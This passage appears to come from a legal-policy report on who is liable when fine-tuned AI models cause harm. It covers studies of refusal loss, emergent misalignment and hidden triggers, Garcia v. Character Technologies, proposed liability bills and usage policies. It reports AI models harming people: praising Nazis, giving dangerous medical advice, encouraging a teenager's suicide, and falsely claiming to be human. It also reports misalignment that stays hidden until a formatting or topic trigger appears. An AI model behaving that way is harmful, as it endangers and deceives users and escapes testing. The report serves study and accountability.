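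Both models are now old, but newer ones behave similarly. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, again with harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. One Llama model had refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it began its answer with a plan for the heist, while a version given the same amount of training on maths word problems still refused.

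The effect depended heavily on the kind of training data. In the main experiment, Alpaca raised harmful compliance in all 21 versions trained on it, by a median of 22 points. Training on medical exam questions or maths problems mostly had little effect, although the maths problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B.

This is only mildly reassuring for the health-technology firm, because its consultation transcripts are conversations rather than exam questions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their originals and found that three families (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) were less safe and a fourth, UltraMedical, was safer. A firm therefore cannot tell from its field alone whether training has made its model more or less safe.

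How well a fine-tuned model does its job doesn't show whether its safeguards have weakened. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) describes a model whose news summaries improved with fine-tuning while its measured rate of unsafe behaviour in Korean rose by 4.5 points. In another test, fine-tuning raised that rate by 14.1 points, but random changes of the same size to the weights produced no detectable rise, so the damage came from something about the training itself rather than from disturbing the weights alone.

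Cao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate harmful requests from harmless ones using each original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the classifier worked as well as before, even in models that now complied with most harmful requests. A fine-tuner that wants to know whether the safeguards survived therefore has to test how the model responds to harmful requests, because its ability to recognise them is weak evidence that it will refuse them.

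### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code when users asked for programming help. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. A version trained on secure code did not behave this way.

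No sensible firm would train a model on such data on purpose, but one might do so by accident if it fine-tuned a coding assistant on its own old programs without knowing how many security holes they contained.

The effect is much less consistent than the first reports suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models, training each twice with different random starting points. They asked the models to complete neutral sentences, such as one about what they would do if a trusted person betrayed them. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and one other very large model became misaligned in both runs, and three more became misaligned in one.

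*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models that found rates of emergent misalignment well under 1 per cent. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good data could quickly repair a misaligned model, but most of this apparent repair vanished once they controlled for answer length. A fine-tuner should treat emergent misalignment as a possible result, especially with a very large model, but not as the expected one.

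Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping fine-tuning early could avoid misalignment with little loss of skill. They saved copies of each model during training, and the last copy without misalignment had, on average, already learned 93 per cent of the task. Customers of closed services such as OpenAI's could not access these intermediate copies, but training GPT-4o in much smaller steps removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill.

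Early stopping was less effective for medical advice than for code. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, and no copy saved earlier in training had learned most of the task without also becoming misaligned. This is less surprising than the result for code, because training a model to endanger patients involves directly training the behaviour that the test measures.

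Dubiński and colleagues found that some defences hide misalignment from ordinary tests. When they diluted the insecure code in the fine-tuning data with helpful, harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code. They then added a system prompt that told the model to write its answer inside a code template. The rate rose to 25 per cent, and it was still 22.3 per cent when insecure code made up only a fifth of the data.

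Nobody reading that system prompt would have thought it dangerous. A fine-tuner could have tested its model in good faith and sold it, and a deployer could then have triggered the problem with an instruction about formatting.

### Paired testing

Hacker and Holweg apply paired testing to an insurance chatbot that discriminates against some customers. If the base model also discriminates, its developer is ultimately responsible. If only the modified version discriminates, the fault lies in the fine-tuning data.

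They extend this reasoning to compensation. They argue that the customiser alone should be liable if the base model does not produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate. The developer should be liable if it does, and both should be jointly liable if both contributed.

This works well when a single change accounts for nearly all the harm. It is harder to apply when two changes are worse together than apart. Take the health app again, with invented results. Investigators send 1,000 messages about urgent symptoms to each of four versions and count the answers that would put a patient in danger:

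| | Without the clinic chain's system prompt | With it |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's base model | 1 | 2 |
| The firm's fine-tuned model | 5 | 40 |

The two changes together add 39 to the count, raising it from 1 to 40. The prompt alone adds 1 and the fine-tuning alone adds 4, so testing each change separately accounts for only 5 of the increase. The other 34 appear only when both changes are present.

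Adding the changes one at a time puts the firm's share of the 39 at either 4 or 38, depending on the order. If the fine-tuning comes first, it adds 4 and the prompt then adds 35. If the prompt comes first, it adds 1 and the fine-tuning then adds 38.

The actual order of events doesn't help much in deciding who is responsible. The chain seems answerable for 35 because it wrote the prompt after the firm had finished its work. But the chain could fairly say that the firm's training made the prompt dangerous, since the same prompt would have been almost harmless on the lab's model.

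The Shapley value, a compromise from game theory, averages over the possible orders and would assign 21 harmful answers to the firm and 18 to the chain. This splits the 34 equally, but nothing in the tests supports an equal split over any other. The figure of 34 also depends on adding the separate effects. The fine-tuning multiplied the base rate by five and the prompt doubled it, so someone who expected the effects to multiply would have predicted 10 harmful answers, leaving 30 unexplained.

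A civil court that asks what is more likely than not could use the tests to find that both changes caused a particular patient's injury. If removing either change would not have led to harmful answers for any other patients, 35 of the 40 patients who received harmful answers (87.5 per cent) would have received a safe one without the prompt. Without the fine-tuning, 38 (95 per cent) would have.

The table does not show which company behaved badly. That depends on facts such as whether the firm warned its customers about instructions on referrals, and the figure of 34 would be the same either way.

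### The base model's hidden share

The lab's model gave only one harmful answer in 1,000, but this is not a sufficient defence, because a base model can behave well when tested and still be easy to make harmful through fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could use models' internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned their answers would be afterwards. The outcome of the fine-tuning therefore depended partly on what the developer had built or failed to build.

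In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) studied how a developer's choices affect a model after fine-tuning. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. Water birds usually appear against water, so a classifier can rely on the background instead of the bird. They trained the base models, to varying degrees, to treat the two backgrounds equally, and then fine-tuned them with separate fairness goals.

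The fine-tuned models did not always keep the base model's fairness. The harder the developer had pushed for fairness, the more accuracy the fine-tuner had to give up to make its own version fair. The developer's choice of fairness measure also affected this trade-off more than the fine-tuner's did. The models were small and sorted pictures of birds, so we can't draw conclusions about chatbots from the numbers. But the experiment shows that a developer can limit what a fine-tuner can achieve, even when the base model has no obvious fault.

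Hopkins and colleagues compare the parts of an AI supply chain to a blended soup. Different combinations of base model and fine-tuning could produce the same final behaviour, so it can be hard to tell what each contributed.

These experiments don't make the lab responsible for everything that happens to its model. Any model can lose its safeguards under some kind of training, and releasing one after sensible tests may still be a permitted risk. But the experiments do weaken Hacker and Holweg's inference that if the base model was clean, whoever changed it is at fault. If the lab knew that its model lost its safeguards much more easily than comparable ones, a clean test result would not excuse its failure to disclose this.

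### Limits on proof

Paired testing requires a copy of the base version, but hosts retire old models and developers replace the files on their download pages. Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository where developers deposit reference copies. They think this is practical because a model takes up only gigabytes or terabytes, whereas the training data is too large and sensitive to upload. They would also put the burden of proof on a developer that had registered no copy, but that would need new legislation.

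The firm has to keep its own model too, because it may not be able to make the same one again. Cao and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning three times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training. Harmful compliance differed between repetitions by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, one repetition crossed their threshold for weakened refusals and another did not. A firm that lost the model's weights and retrained from the same transcripts could produce a model that was safer or less safe than the one that harmed the patient.

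Replies also vary from run to run, so small differences take many runs to detect. In the invented example, adding the prompt raises the base model's failures from 1 to 2 in 1,000 runs. Investigators would need more than 20,000 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference that small at the usual level of significance. Statistical significance is therefore an awkward test for liability. With enough runs, even a base model that fails once in 1,000 will produce a statistically significant number of failures, although the finished app fails 40 times as often.

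Scoring adds further uncertainty. Cao and colleagues had two AI judges decide whether the model had complied, and the judges agreed on 98.7 per cent of answers from the LoRA versions. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, judges rated how well aligned each answer was and agreed only moderately. Deciding whether "rest and see how you feel" is dangerous advice for a tight chest is more like rating alignment than judging compliance, so doctors should probably check the disputed answers.

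Undisclosed training data may be the most serious obstacle for investigators. In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment appeared when a prompt resembled the bad part of the training data. One model was trained on recipes that were all safe except the fish recipes, each of which contained a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. An investigator who had never seen the recipes would have had no reason to ask about fishing.

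A fine-tuned model can therefore pass a paired test simply because nobody tried the wording that makes it fail. If the deployer kept the exact message and system prompt from the day of the injury, rerunning them avoids much of this problem, but it will not show how many other patients are at risk.

### A duty to retest and a duty to warn

Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that fine-tuning might break the causal link between the base model's developer and the harm, at least where the original model could not have done that harm. They also thought it unclear whether anyone would be liable under the law at the time. On the prevailing German view, the fine-tuner's carelessness would not be enough to break the link. Even if the link holds, the developer has a defence if the risk it took was permitted. It is harder to decide whether a fine-tuner who meant no harm was careless at all.

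A small firm that fine-tuned a chat model in early 2023 could honestly have been surprised when the model stopped refusing dangerous requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites five studies, published between 2023 and 2025, in which fine-tuning on ordinary data weakened a model's safety. A company that sells fine-tuned models in late 2026 should know about them. In *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, Leyi Zhang (2026) proposes an objective standard of foreseeability for the new capabilities that fine-tuning creates. A court would then ask what a reasonable fine-tuner would have expected, so a firm could not defend itself by saying it hadn't read the research.

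The firm can foresee that retraining may change the model's behaviour in unintended ways, and that is reason enough to test the model again. It need not have foreseen the exact mechanism. Emergent misalignment is still hard to predict, and a firm working with a small model has little reason to expect it.

This duty belongs mainly to the fine-tuner, because it has the modified model and knows what the model is for. Qi and colleagues argue that an education company building a tutor for schoolchildren, for example, should invest as much in safety as the original developer did. That seems excessive for a small company if it means spending the same amount. Repeating the original safety tests is a more reasonable minimum. The main test sets in these studies contained only a few hundred harmful requests.

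The retest also has to cover the relevant danger. Most of the experiments measured whether models would help with harmful requests, but the patient with the tight chest asked for nothing harmful. If the firm never checked whether its model still refused to explain how to rob a bank, that would be careless, but under the protective-purpose test it would not make the firm responsible for her heart attack. The relevant failure would be not testing how the model handled emergencies.

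Williams and colleagues point out that downstream developers may know too little about the underlying model to find the risks of their own changes, while the original developers cannot predict every change that others will make. They recommend voluntary guidance for both groups and expect that some regulation of the original developers will be necessary. They would also place duties on downstream developers where those developers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

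A duty to warn is fair to developers because it requires them to disclose only what they know or could easily find out. A useful warning would name the kinds of data that weakened the particular model and the training settings that limited the damage. It would also include the developer's tests so that the fine-tuner could repeat them. A general notice that fine-tuning may affect safety would do little good now that the problem is familiar.

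A developer that hosts the fine-tuning can reasonably do more, such as testing each new model before the customer receives it. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend that hosts also provide intermediate copies of the model and tools for monitoring alignment.

Both duties should therefore exist, but breaking one matters for liability only if keeping it would have helped. A warning about weakened refusals would have changed nothing for a firm that already knew of the problem and decided not to test. The size of a test also matters. In the invented example, the firm's fine-tuned model fails 5 times in 1,000, and a test of 100 messages would have had a 61 per cent chance of finding no harmful answers. The clinic chain's finished app fails 40 times in 1,000, and the same test would have had a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one, so the chain would find it very hard to argue that testing would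 have made no difference.

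## Garcia v. Character Technologies and US proposals on who should be liable

A developer that only releases a model can argue that others decided how to use it. That defence is harder for a supplier that also helps its customers build the product. This issue arose in a Florida lawsuit over a teenager's death, in which the boy's mother accused Google of supplying the technology behind a companion chatbot.

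### The claims against Character Technologies and Google

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The company's app, Character.AI, lets people chat with AI characters. Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised Garcia's allegations in a May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

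Sewell started using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He became withdrawn and quit his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked one of the characters what she would say if he came home to her right then. The reply encouraged him, and he took his own life moments later.

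Garcia accused Character Technologies of negligence, of supplying a defective product without adequate warnings, and of deceiving its users, among other things. Some of the defects she described were in how the characters wrote. They imitated human hesitation with sounds like "Uhm", and many insisted they were real people. Other defects were in the app around the model, which did not check users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content. A model's supplier may influence how the characters write, but it usually has no say over age checks.

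The case against Google rested on the founders' history. Shazeer and De Freitas had developed LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation, as engineers at Google. In 2021 Google refused to release it, citing the company's safety and fairness policies. Some employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into such a model's text. The two engineers left that November and founded Character Technologies. Garcia alleged that they had first built the app's model at Google, and that Google later provided essential computing power to their company. In August 2024, after Sewell's death, Google licensed Character Technologies' model and rehired both founders in a $2.7 billion deal.

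If Garcia was right about the model's origin, Google was its original developer, and Character Technologies developed it further and deployed it. Otherwise, Character Technologies was both developer and deployer, and Google mainly supplied it with computing power.

### Why the claims against Google survived

Google asked Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they could plausibly make the defendant liable. Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Garcia had alleged no physical contact and the conduct was directed at her son. The other claims against Google went ahead.

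The most important of these for AI supply chains treated Google as the maker of a component. Conway applied a Florida rule based on section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A component's maker can be liable for harm caused by the finished product in two situations:

- The component itself is defective, and the defect causes the harm.
- The maker takes a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

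A company that supplies a component that is not defective, and takes no substantial part in integrating it into the finished product, is normally not liable even if that product is dangerous.

Conway said that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. She cited a case in which companies did not become component suppliers when a generic drug manufacturer copied their labels. This reasoning protects a lab that publishes a training method, but it is less helpful to one that releases open weights, because the weights themselves end up in the product.

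Garcia's complaint alleged more than the use of public technology. It said Google contributed intellectual property to the app's design and supplied specialised chips without which the app "wouldn't be a product". Judge Conway thought this could amount to substantial participation in integrating Google's technology into the app. She contrasted it with a case in which designing car seats together with the carmaker was not enough to make the seat maker liable.

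That comparison arguably favours Google. The seat maker had at least worked on the design, whereas a chip supplier may have no influence over what the characters write or who may talk to them. The dates also weaken the claim, because Google's cloud partnership with Character Technologies began in May 2023, when the app had been public for months and Sewell was already using it. The allegation that the founders had built the model at Google was stronger, but Garcia would have had to prove it at trial.

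Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Garcia would have had to prove that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial assistance. Conway thought Google's knowledge that Character Technologies was distributing a defective product could be inferred from Google's internal research into LaMDA's dangers. Routine business services do not count as substantial assistance, but Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

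The negligence ruling comes closest to the risk-creation test. Florida law does not normally require anyone to prevent another person's suicide unless they have taken custody or control of that person. Conway relied instead on a broader principle, that a duty arises when someone's activity creates a general and foreseeable risk of harm that they can control. She found that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app. This reasoning fits Character Technologies much better than Google, which had not released it. Conway did not explain separately how Google could have controlled the risk.

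Google told Law360 that it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". Garcia's lawyer Matt Bergman called the component ruling historic, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The ruling was significant, but it was a preliminary decision by a single trial judge.

### Settlement and bankruptcy

The case never reached trial. A court filing of 7 January 2026 shows that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, according to Duffy's CNN report, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree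 to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability. No court therefore decided whether Google had supplied a component, or whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. It blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) and said it would close the platform if it could not find a suitable buyer. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). A bankruptcy like this gives anyone with an unpaid claim a reason to pursue a solvent supplier instead.

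### Supplying a model and helping to design the product

Suppose a start-up runs a companion app for teenagers on a lab's model. A 15-year-old becomes dependent on one of the app's characters and harms himself after a long conversation with it. How the four questions apply to the lab depends on what it did besides supplying the model.

First, suppose the lab sold access to a general-purpose model after sensible testing and warned customers not to offer it to children without further safeguards. The lab was a but-for cause of the harm, but it took a permitted risk, so it is not responsible under question 2. The component rule leads to the same result because the model was sound and the lab took no part in integrating it.

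A "sound" general-purpose model is harder to define than a sound car seat. The ability to play a lover convincingly is harmless in a writing tool for adult novelists but dangerous in an app for children, so it makes more sense to call the start-up's app defective than the model. But a model that encouraged self-harm in ordinary conversations would be a defective component in any app.

A model that behaves well until someone fine-tunes it falls in between. If the lab invites customers to fine-tune its model, and routine training destroys the model's safeguards much more easily than those of comparable models, a court could reasonably treat that weakness as a defect in the component. The lab would have a better defence if it had never offered the model for fine-tuning or had specifically warned customers about the weakness.

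Suppose instead that the lab's engineers worked with the start-up to keep teenagers talking for longer and trained the characters to insist that they were human. The lab then helped to create the danger of dependence, and that danger came about. The boy's own act would not necessarily break the causal link between the lab's conduct and the harm, because a child who believes that a character is real has not knowingly accepted the risk. The duty to design a product for teenagers carefully exists partly to prevent psychological harm, so the answer to question 4 also supports holding both the lab and the start-up responsible.

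The lab's help must concern the feature that caused the harm. If its engineers only sped up replies, and the harm resulted from missing age checks, their work had nothing to do with the defect. Similarly, a host that offers standard fine-tuning tools has not helped design every model its customers make. It would be closer to doing so if it chose the training data or decided how the finished characters should behave.

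Another of Garcia's claims raises question 4 more directly. She argued that the defendants had broken a Florida law against simulating sexual activity live online for a viewer under 16. Conway let the claim proceed because neither side had properly argued whether the chats fit that description. At trial, the defendants could have argued that the law exists to protect children from sexual exploitation, not suicide. Garcia could have replied that it also protects them from the psychological damage such exploitation causes. Her reply would have been persuasive if the sexual conversations had deepened Sewell's dependence, but less so if other conversations had.

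### Negligence and foreseeability

Garcia relied on strict liability as well as negligence. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends negligence as the main basis for claims against developers of general-purpose models, partly because it takes better account than strict liability does of the benefits that risky activities bring to others. Permitted risk depends on a similar weighing of risks against benefits. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted in JURIST, fears that strict liability would discourage companies from deploying systems that do more good than harm.

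Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model behaved much as a human criminal would, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect, a claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. This would help victims who cannot find out how a company trained its model, but it would not show which company was careless when several had changed the model.

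Ramakrishnan warns that liability can also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. The aiding-and-abetting claim against Google is an example, because Garcia used Google's own research as evidence of what the company knew. A company that had done no such research would have been harder to sue on that claim, although a court could still have found it negligent for failing to investigate. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after harm occurs is not enough and that government bodies or independent experts must check how developers investigate and reduce risks.

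A developer might instead argue that nobody could have foreseen what its model did. Abungu (2026) replies in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that this unpredictability results from developers' own choices, because they often put performance ahead of making a system understandable. The argument concerns personal injuries caused by AI agents that work with little or no human oversight. In one example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient's surgery low priority, and the patient dies.

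Abungu proposes that courts treat it as foreseeable that such agents may injure people through malfunction, misalignment or misuse when deciding whether a developer owed a duty of care. Courts would still examine the particular facts when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote. The proposal would prevent developers from escaping liability early by describing an accident so specifically that nobody could have predicted it.

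The argument is weaker against fine-tuners, because they did not choose to make the base model opaque. Their choice to retrain it is a reason to require them to retest it, but not to hold them responsible for every hidden weakness in the original.

### How the proposals treat modified models

A California law, AB 316, already prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Each party can still argue that another party was responsible.

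Other proposals would go further in deciding which party is liable. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate, a bill that would create federal product liability rules for AI. The bill's tracking page on wtfvote.us lists no action after its referral to the Judiciary Committee. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures.

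The venture capital firm a16z argues instead, in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, that liability should depend mainly on how people use AI. The firm invests in AI companies, so it has a financial interest in limiting their liability. It was one of Character.AI's backers, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

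| | AI LEAD Act | Future of Life Institute | a16z |
|---|---|---|---|
| When modification shifts liability | A deployer makes a deliberate change "not authorized or reasonably anticipated by the developer" that alters the product's purpose, use, function or design | The change affects the model's behaviour or risks in a way "not reasonably foreseeable" to the developer and is the proximate cause of the harm | No separate rule for modifiers |
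| What does not count | Changes that only reduce a risk, and uses the developer intended | "Routine fine-tuning", prompts, retrieval, and changes the developer should have known its release would enable | Not applicable |
| The original developer's position | Free of strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by the modification | No longer the manufacturer if it proves that the exception applies | Liable when it is clearly responsible |
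| When several companies are liable | Each is "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" it caused | A victim can recover from any of them, and they then divide the cost | Each pays only its own share |

Under the Senate bill, the firm that fine-tuned the health model might be liable as a developer on the ground that it substantially modified the model. This is doubtful if the lab had offered the model for fine-tuning, because the lab would then have authorised the change. The bill also counts anyone who designs an AI system as a developer, and counts fine-tuning as design, so the firm could be the developer of its own version without having made a substantial modification. This second reading makes more sense, because the firm chose the training data and could test the result.

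The clinic chain might be dismissed from the case even though its prompt caused much of the harm. On request, a court would have to dismiss a deployer if the developer was also a party and able to pay, unless the deployer had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A developer that lets customers write system prompts will often anticipate instructions about hospital referrals, so the chain's prompt might not count as a substantial modification. A court could still keep the chain in the case by treating the finished app as a separate system that the chain had designed.

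The word "solely" gives the lab little protection once its model has contributed to a harmful answer. But the lab would not be strictly liable just because its model was one of several causes. The claimant would still have to prove that the model was defective when the lab supplied it.

The Senate bill also contains a version of the protective-purpose test. A product that breaks a safety rule would count as defective only "with respect to the risks sought to be reduced" by that rule. As under section 29 of the *Restatement*, the harm would have to match the risk, so a skipped privacy review would not count in the heart-attack case.

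The Future of Life Institute's bill would leave more responsibility with the original developer. Its exclusion for changes that a release foreseeably enables is very broad for open-weight models. A developer of image models knows that some people will retrain them to make fake nudes, so it could remain the manufacturer even when someone does this deliberately. German law would normally treat such deliberate retraining as an intervening act.

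A developer that remained the manufacturer would not automatically be liable, because a victim would still have to prove that the model had a defect and that the defect caused the harm. Courts would consider whether the model's safeguards were reasonably robust against removal by fine-tuning and whether anyone had retested the model after it was modified. Both factors are sensible given the experiments on harmless training data. It is less clear that the developer should always have to prove that a modification was substantial, because although it has the records of its own model, the fine-tuner has the new training data.

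Under a16z's proposal, courts would presume that people who use AI to break the law or generate unlawful content are liable for the output they prompted. A defendant could rebut this presumption by showing that the developer was clearly responsible, for instance because it had intentionally designed the product for wrongdoing. The firm argues that developers could nearly eliminate misuse only by making their tools much less useful, and that liability for misuse would discourage open-source releases.

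The argument is reasonable when someone repeatedly manipulates a general-purpose model into helping with a fraud, but it is no help in deciding who should be liable when the user is the victim. Sewell and the patient with the tight chest both prompted the replies that harmed them, and neither was trying to do anything unlawful. a16z accepts that medicine, mental health and use by children may need special rules, so its general presumption may not apply to either case.

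In autumn 2026, several senators from both parties pushed to make both makers and users civilly and criminally liable when someone misuses an advanced model, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent harms such as cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. A fine-tuner could count as either a maker or a user, so lawmakers using those terms would have to specify which.

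The proposals differ most when one of the responsible companies is bankrupt. Suppose a court awards a family $10 million and finds the start-up 80 per cent at fault and the lab 20 per cent. If the start-up has no money, the family would receive $2 million under a16z's rule. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, it could recover the full amount from the lab, which would then have a claim for $8 million against the bankrupt start-up. It seems fairer for the lab to bear that loss than the family, provided the lab was itself at fault.

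The Senate bill's wording is hard to apply here. Joint and several liability normally lets a victim recover the whole loss from one defendant, but the bill limits it to the portion each company caused. That portion may be impossible to calculate when two changes do most of their harm in combination, as in the invented tests of the health app. The bill would also make a deployer liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. That would help a victim if the app ran on a foreign company's model, but not if the app's maker had gone bankrupt.

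Both bills would limit developers' use of contracts to avoid liability. The Senate bill would make terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limited a developer's liability. The Future of Life Institute's bill would invalidate any clause that required a business customer to cover a frontier developer's liability under the Act. Under either bill, the lab could still tell the health-technology firm how to use its model, but it could not use such a clause to make the firm pay for the lab's own carelessness.

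## What usage policies and licences require of those who build on a model

Developers already use contracts to set rules for customers who build on their models. A company that hosts a model publishes a usage policy, and one that releases weights can put conditions in the licence. The terms vary. Google's would forbid the app that told the heart-attack patient to rest, OpenAI's and Anthropic's would allow it only with a clinician involved, and a permissive open-source licence would not restrict it.

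### Hosted models

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* dates from 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms. Google sets out its rules in several documents, chiefly the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), effective 23 March, and the *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last changed on 17 December. Google's *Abuse monitoring* page explains how it checks that customers comply.

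Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all ban child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, help with self-harm, fraud, malicious hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. Anthropic and Google also prohibit sexual content for adults, so a service like Alien Chat would break their terms in any country. OpenAI has no general ban on such content.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
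| Medical advice | Tailored advice that requires a licence needs "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" | A qualified person must review it before the patient receives it | Not allowed, nor is clinical use |
| Other high-stakes uses | Human review of automated actions in areas such as housing, credit and jobs | Qualified review of recommendations in similar areas | Human supervision of automated decisions that damage people's rights |
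| Telling people they are dealing with AI | No general duty, but a ban on deceit and impersonation | Required in every consumer chatbot, and again with high-risk advice | No general duty, but a ban on passing off AI content as human in order to deceive |
| Children | Builders must not expose them to age-inappropriate content | Products for children must follow extra guidelines | No apps aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them |
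| Monitoring and sanctions | Monitors use and may withhold access; builders can appeal | Monitors use and may warn, slow, limit, suspend or end access | Scans use automatically and by hand; may review apps with looser safety settings |

The clinic chain's app replies to patients without a clinician, so it would break all three companies' rules. Anthropic expressly requires review when a model interprets a person's symptoms for triage, and the reviewer must have the authority to change the advice. OpenAI does not define "appropriate involvement", so a doctor who approved the app's design but never saw its replies might satisfy its rule, but not Anthropic's.

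Hosts hardly need a separate rule for fine-tuned versions, because a retrained model that stays on the host's servers is still part of the host's service. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers its models for health software, nevertheless applies explicitly to "Model Derivatives" as well as the original models, and it forbids customers from letting others misuse either.

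In a chain of three companies, it also matters whether the fine-tuner may pass the model on. Anyone who gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models needs its prior approval, but a company that only builds them into an application does not. The health-technology firm falls between these cases, since it sells a retrained model to clinics that build their own apps.

From September 2025, Anthropic applied its high-risk requirements only to consumer products, not to products sold between businesses. Its 2026 policy applies them to anyone who uses its models to make a high-risk recommendation. The requirements would now cover, for example, a tool that recommends to the clinic chain's own staff which patients to see first.

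A firm that builds on a model may have contract terms beyond the developer's public policy. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) says that existing agreements continue to apply, including any express permissions they contain. A court would therefore need both the firm's agreement and the version of the policy in force on the day of the harm.

### Open weights

Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, dated 5 April 2025, incorporates an acceptable use policy, which makes it more like the terms of a company that hosts its own models than most open-weight licences are. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 under the MIT licence with one added condition. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the Apache License 2.0, which the Apache Software Foundation published for ordinary software in January 2004, before large language models existed.

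| | Llama 4 | Kimi K2.5 | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | A long list, including violence, self-harm and unlicensed medical practice | None | None |
| Safety duties towards users | Disclose known dangers of the AI system | None | None |
| Credit | Display "Built with Llama"; begin a fine-tuned model's name with "Llama" | Display the model's name if the product has over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Keep existing notices and mark changed files |
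| Terms to pass on | A copy of the licence, with derivatives too | The copyright and licence notice | A copy of the licence; modifiers may add terms for their own changes |
| Warranty and indemnity | No warranty; the builder covers Meta against third-party claims | No warranty or indemnity | No warranty; a builder that offers its own must protect contributors from the resulting claims |
| Ending the licence | Meta may end it for a breach, and the builder must then delete the model | No provision | Patent rights end if the builder sues over patents in the work |

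Meta also withholds rights in Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies based in the EU.

The Llama licence gives Meta about as much formal control over its fine-tuners as a host has. But if the health-technology firm breached the licence, Meta would probably learn of it from press reports, and would need the firm's cooperation or a court's help to enforce deletion.

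Meta requires those who build on its models to disclose "known dangers", but a fine-tuner that never retests its model may not know of any. The duty would be more useful if it also covered dangers that reasonable testing would reveal. The experiments on harmless training data show why such testing is necessary.

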